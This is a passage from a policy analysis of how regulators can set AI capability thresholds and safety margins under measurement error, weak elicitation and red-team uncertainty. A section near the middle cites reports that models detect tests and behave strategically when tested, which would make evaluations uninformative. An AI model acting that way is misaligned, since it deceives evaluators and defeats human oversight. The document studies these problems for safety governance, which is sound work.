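The trigger changes slowly as the cost ratio rises. With σ at 5, raising the ratio from 19 to 999 lowers the trigger by 7 points, while doubling σ at a ratio of 19 lowers it by 8. Two people who disagree fifty-fold about the cost of a disaster could therefore roughly agree on the trigger if they agree about the measurement error.

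Engineers call the distance between the limit and the trigger a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, notes that without one, a decision about an item measured right at the limit has a 50% chance of being wrong. A guard band reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so its direction depends on which is worse. In the guide's example, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h, because their radar has an error of 2%. This margin protects the driver, but a safety threshold needs the opposite margin, with the trigger set below the limit.

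Officials usually know something about a model before testing it, and that knowledge can change the trigger considerably. If experience with similar models suggests a level of about 70, give or take 10, then a score of 92 on a test with a σ of 5 is more likely to overstate the model's level. Taking that experience into account raises the trigger from 92 to about 98. Developers therefore have a reason to argue that their models are probably weak, so officials should settle their expectations before they see the score.

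### Allowing for weak elicitation

So far, errors have been as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Weak elicitation only lowers it. If it costs the model *b* points on average, the best estimate of *c* is *m* + *b*, and the trigger becomes

*m* = *T* − *b* − 1.645σ

If *b* is 8 and σ is 5, the trigger falls from about 92 to about 84. (Contamination inflates scores, so it makes *b* negative.) OIML assumes that testers have already corrected for the systematic errors they recognise. AI testers often can't make this correction because they don't know how well the model would have done with better elicitation.

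Uncertainty about *b* lowers the trigger further. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a random error of 5 and an uncertainty of 12 about *b* give a total of 13. The trigger is then 100 − 8 − 1.645 × 13, or about 71. Repeating the test a hundred times would cut the random error to 0.5 but raise the trigger only to 72. Leaving the random error at 5 and reducing the uncertainty about *b* to 5 would raise the trigger to 80, so improving elicitation is a much better use of the testers' time than repeating the test.

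*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared minimum threshold for hacking ability, measured with TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. To standardize elicitation, every model would get the same harness and 100 million tokens. This makes results comparable, but models keep improving as the token budget grows, with no plateau so far. A model that fails within the official budget might therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

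The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose also guards against overestimating a model's ability, when underestimating it is the more serious mistake for safety. A model would cross the threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%. With their method, even a single success puts the lower end above zero, so the decision can still depend on one lucky attempt, which they chose the lower end to avoid. The upper end matters more for safety because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 31%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

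The rarer a harmful behaviour is, the less evidence of safety a test provides when it finds none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose officials think a model's rate of harmful answers to the test prompts is equally likely to be 1%, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5%, which would be acceptable. After 520 prompts with no harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower it only to about 44%.

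Kaur's formula also gives the number of clean answers needed to bring the probability down to the 5% in the earlier example:

| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | About 585 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 5,900 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | About 590,000 |

Skilled testers can reach the same confidence with far fewer attempts, if their methods work on dangerous models and fail on safe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. Two failed campaigns by that team would lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to about 1%. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, the probability would still be about 12% after five failures.

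### Where the rule breaks

The formula needs values for *T*, σ, *F* and *M*, and people dispute all four.

Companies disagree on where to set *T* and on what it should measure. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks at three companies. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that postponed setting thresholds for some potentially dangerous capabilities because the company did not yet know where they should be. Uncertainty about *T* calls for a wider margin, just as measurement error does. If the best guess for *T* is 100 but could easily be off by 10, the trigger for a test with a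 σ of 5 falls from 92 to 82.

Testers can estimate part of σ by repeating a test, but repetition does not show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks or harness. Esposito and Zhang's formula also implies that σ grows as a benchmark ages, so a margin that is wide enough one year may be too narrow the next.

Judging how serious each kind of error would be is even harder. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024), a review of clinical trials, calls the usual error rates of 5% for false positives and 10% or 20% for false negatives arbitrary because they ignore how serious each mistake is. A regulator who adopted 5% out of habit would be treating one kind of error as 19 times as serious as the other without defending that choice.

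Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to a capable hacking model to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in damage a year. The researchers acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own guesses. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any threshold, so *M* is especially uncertain for one of the gravest dangers.

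Even if people agreed on the facts, they would weigh the consequences of errors differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the medical rule according to whether patients mind a treatment's side effects more or less than the disease. With AI, the company bears most of the burden of a false alarm and the public bears most of the harm from a miss, so they have reason to prefer different thresholds.

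Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the events that treatment is supposed to prevent. Officials could make the same mistake if they define a dangerous model as one that *will* cause a catastrophe. *p* would then already include the chance that somebody misuses the model, so reducing *M* because misuse is unlikely would count that chance again and set the trigger too high.

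The rule also treats all misses alike, although missing a model at 150 is probably much worse than missing one at 101. And *c* may not be a single quantity. Hacking, for example, involves both finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but its advantage at finding them was less clear. They would therefore track the two skills separately.

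Using separate triggers raises the chance of at least one mistake. If a model scores just below the trigger on ten unrelated capabilities, and each has a 5% chance of really being above the dangerous level, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. To keep the overall chance at 5%, officials would have to lower each trigger from 92 to about 87, which would cause more false alarms.

### Does ignorance of the human-AI gap make thresholds unreliable?

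The case that it does can be set out in steps:

1. A threshold is reliable only if officials can keep misses and false alarms within limits they have chosen.
2. Many thresholds define danger by comparison with people, such as a company's research staff.
3. To know whether a model has crossed such a threshold, testers must know how it compares with those people.
4. Testers know this poorly, and they disagree about how large their error is.
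5. Therefore officials cannot keep the mistakes within their chosen limits.

The first step is close to a definition. The second is true of many company thresholds, but not of thresholds based on training computation or of the EU's comparison between models. The third is weaker than it looks. For instance, testers can find out whether a model helps novices make a weapon by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. This experiment requires human participants, but testers don't need to know how the model itself compares with a person.

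The fourth step is well supported for general reasoning and less so for a specific task done by a well-described group. The conclusion depends as much on disagreement about the size of the error as on the size itself. If everyone agreed that σ was 20, officials could set the trigger at 67 and accept many false alarms. When nobody knows whether σ is 5 or 20, they can't tell whether a trigger of 84 is too cautious or not cautious enough. The argument therefore holds against thresholds that compare broad abilities with people's, but not against all thresholds.

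Critics of human-level thresholds go further and argue that comparing AI with humans is irrelevant because harm depends on specific capabilities. Chess programs overtook the best players by searching enormous numbers of positions, without matching their intuition. An AI system could likewise hack into a bank while being worse than a child at some everyday task. TLO shows that a test can avoid human comparison, since a model that completes all 32 steps can attack that simulated network regardless of how well people would do. This objection is convincing for dangers that officials can name and test.

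It is less convincing for misuse that nobody has thought to test for. Since AI scores on different tests tend to rise together, a high score for general reasoning is some evidence of strength in untested areas, but it is imprecise. If the correlation between general reasoning and an untested capability were 0.8, and that capability varied between models with a standard deviation of 20, predicting it from the reasoning score would leave an error of 12. The margin would then need to be 20 points, instead of the 8 needed for a direct test with a σ of 5.

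Automated research is another reason to care about broad ability. It requires a system to choose problems, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and no short list of skills covers all of these. Anterola and colleagues would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend, rather than tie automated research to a particular harm.

General reasoning may also matter for loss of human control, since a system that can plan and understand its situation would be harder to supervise. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell tests apart from real use. Kaur explains that if a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, every result reflects that strategy, so even a large set of specific tests could reveal little about what the model would do elsewhere.

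These replies show that broad reasoning matters, but not that reaching human level does. A system could be dangerous in all three ways while remaining below human level in some respects. Regulators could sensibly use specific capabilities to trigger strict safeguards and broad reasoning scores to decide how widely to test.

### Ways to reduce the error

Several remedies could make thresholds more reliable. They reduce different errors, so regulators will usually need more than one.

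| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Misses caused by measurement error | More false alarms |
| Several indicators together | Random error and gaps in a single test | Little benefit if the tests share a flaw |
| Scheduled revision | Outdated tests and limits | Administrative work and repeated lobbying |
| Duties on companies | Mistakes about which model is dangerous | Covers harmless products and can miss small firms |
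| Outside evaluation | Weak elicitation and self-serving judgements | Needs secure access and scarce experts |
| Incident reports | Wrong beliefs about where danger begins | Evidence may come only after harm |
| Safety cases | Gaps between test results and real use | Relies heavily on expert judgement |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already requires safety margins from companies that sign it. A margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code does not set a number. The margin must also account for uncertainty about sources of risk (such as later improvements in capability), assessments (including under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments), and safeguards (which people may get around). Each company must describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for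 going ahead would no longer hold.

Past accuracy is the most useful item on this list because it lets a company estimate its own error. If five earlier assessments were too low by 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12 points, the average bias would be 7 points and the standard deviation about 3.5, so the formula would give a trigger of about 87. Five cases are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and the usual correction for small samples would lower the trigger to about 85. Without a method like this, two companies with identical evidence could choose very different margins and both call them appropriate.

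Margins also give developers who want to avoid false alarms a reason to pay for better tests. A harmless model with a true level of 84 would score above the trigger 6% of the time when σ is 5, but 52% of the time when σ is 10.

Combining several indicators can reduce random error, though by less when their errors are correlated. Averaging four independent tests, each with a σ of 10, cuts the error to 5. If their errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because all four use public questions, the error falls only to about 8. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining capability with other evidence, such as the available defences and current threats, in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one factor updates the others. The network can account for the same capability being manageable in one setting and intolerable in another,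 but somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

Scheduled revisions help keep limits up to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that the number would grow faster each year. Frequent reviews also allow narrower margins. If capability rises by one point a month, a limit needs 12 extra points of margin to stay safe between yearly reviews, but only 6 if reviews happen every six months.

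Some proposals would regulate companies instead of individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that rules written for earlier models would not have covered reasoning models, although these were among the most capable. It adds that "the model" may stop being a stable object if systems keep learning after release. A company is easier to identify, and its duties can cover research, internal use and security as well as products. But officials would still need a threshold to decide which companies are important enough to cover.

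In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) instead propose regulating how people use AI and the effects it has. They argue that a general-purpose model raises different concerns when it screens job applicants than when it writes children's stories, so rules for the model as a whole rely on technical properties that are poor proxies for harm. Their approach works well where a known business uses AI for a lawful purpose, but it is harder to apply to a terrorist, who won't follow rules about use. Wang and colleagues would also strengthen constraints on harm outside the AI system, which for weapons could include checks on who buys dangerous materials.

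Outside evaluators can reduce the bias from weak elicitation, since they have less to gain from a low score. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But good evaluators and test questions are scarce. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will invest too little in valid tests because much of the benefit goes to others, and they recommend sustained public funding.

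Incident reports help officials estimate *T*, the dangerous level. If models that scored 80 are already contributing to serious attacks, an estimate of 100 is too high. To encourage reporting, the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and calls for companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong. Reports are most useful for harms that begin small and recur, and offer much less protection against a catastrophe with no earlier warning.

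A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can cover safeguards and users as well as test scores, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a long argument can make weak evidence look strong. Kaur's method could help reviewers decide how much weight to give each clean result before they combine it with the rest.

### Waiting for evidence or acting early

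People who want to wait for better evidence point out that regulation has downsides too. A premature rule can delay useful products and favour companies that can afford lawyers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recounts critics' argument that the precautionary principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up too many of the gains from new technology. Precaution can also go too far under the decision rule. If someone claims that a miss would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act at a probability of one in a million. With σ at 10, the trigger would be about 52, and it would depend entirely on the far end of the bell curve, where nobody has data to check it.

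Those who favour acting early reply that waiting also has consequences, which can be harder to reverse. A government can repeal a registration rule, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that cost-benefit analysis can support precaution when AI systems are closely connected to other systems, because one failure may spread. For example, a fault in a system that runs critical infrastructure could quickly damage others that depend on it. Officials might therefore respond to interim test results without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk. The EU's Code also endorses precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

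Much of the dispute becomes easier to resolve if officials separate duties by how burdensome they are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends imperfect thresholds for process duties, such as registering a model, because a false alarm does little damage and registration helps the government see what companies are building. It accepts that restrictions on deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis. The decision rule also supports requiring registration on weaker evidence than a ban. If a miss does 999 times as much harm as an unnecessary registration, but only 4 times as much as an unnecessary ban, officials using a test with a σ of 10 should require registration at a score of 69 and impose a ban at 92.

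For costly duties, the case for waiting depends on whether measurements improve faster than models do. Suppose a model scores 80 and the trigger is 84. In six months, better tests could halve σ from 10 to 5 and raise the trigger to 92. If models improve by one point a month, the best one will then score 86, and officials will have more accurate tests and a margin of six points instead of four. If models improve by two points a month, the best one will score 92 and will have reached the trigger while officials waited.

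California's SB 53 regulates AI companies now while trying to improve the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The disclosures can show whether earlier assessments were accurate, which regulators need to know to set a safety margin. But the approach works only if officials can check what companies tell them. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also identify AI that fully automates its own research as a new challenge for the state. With such automation, models could improve faster than officials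 could collect and check the evidence.
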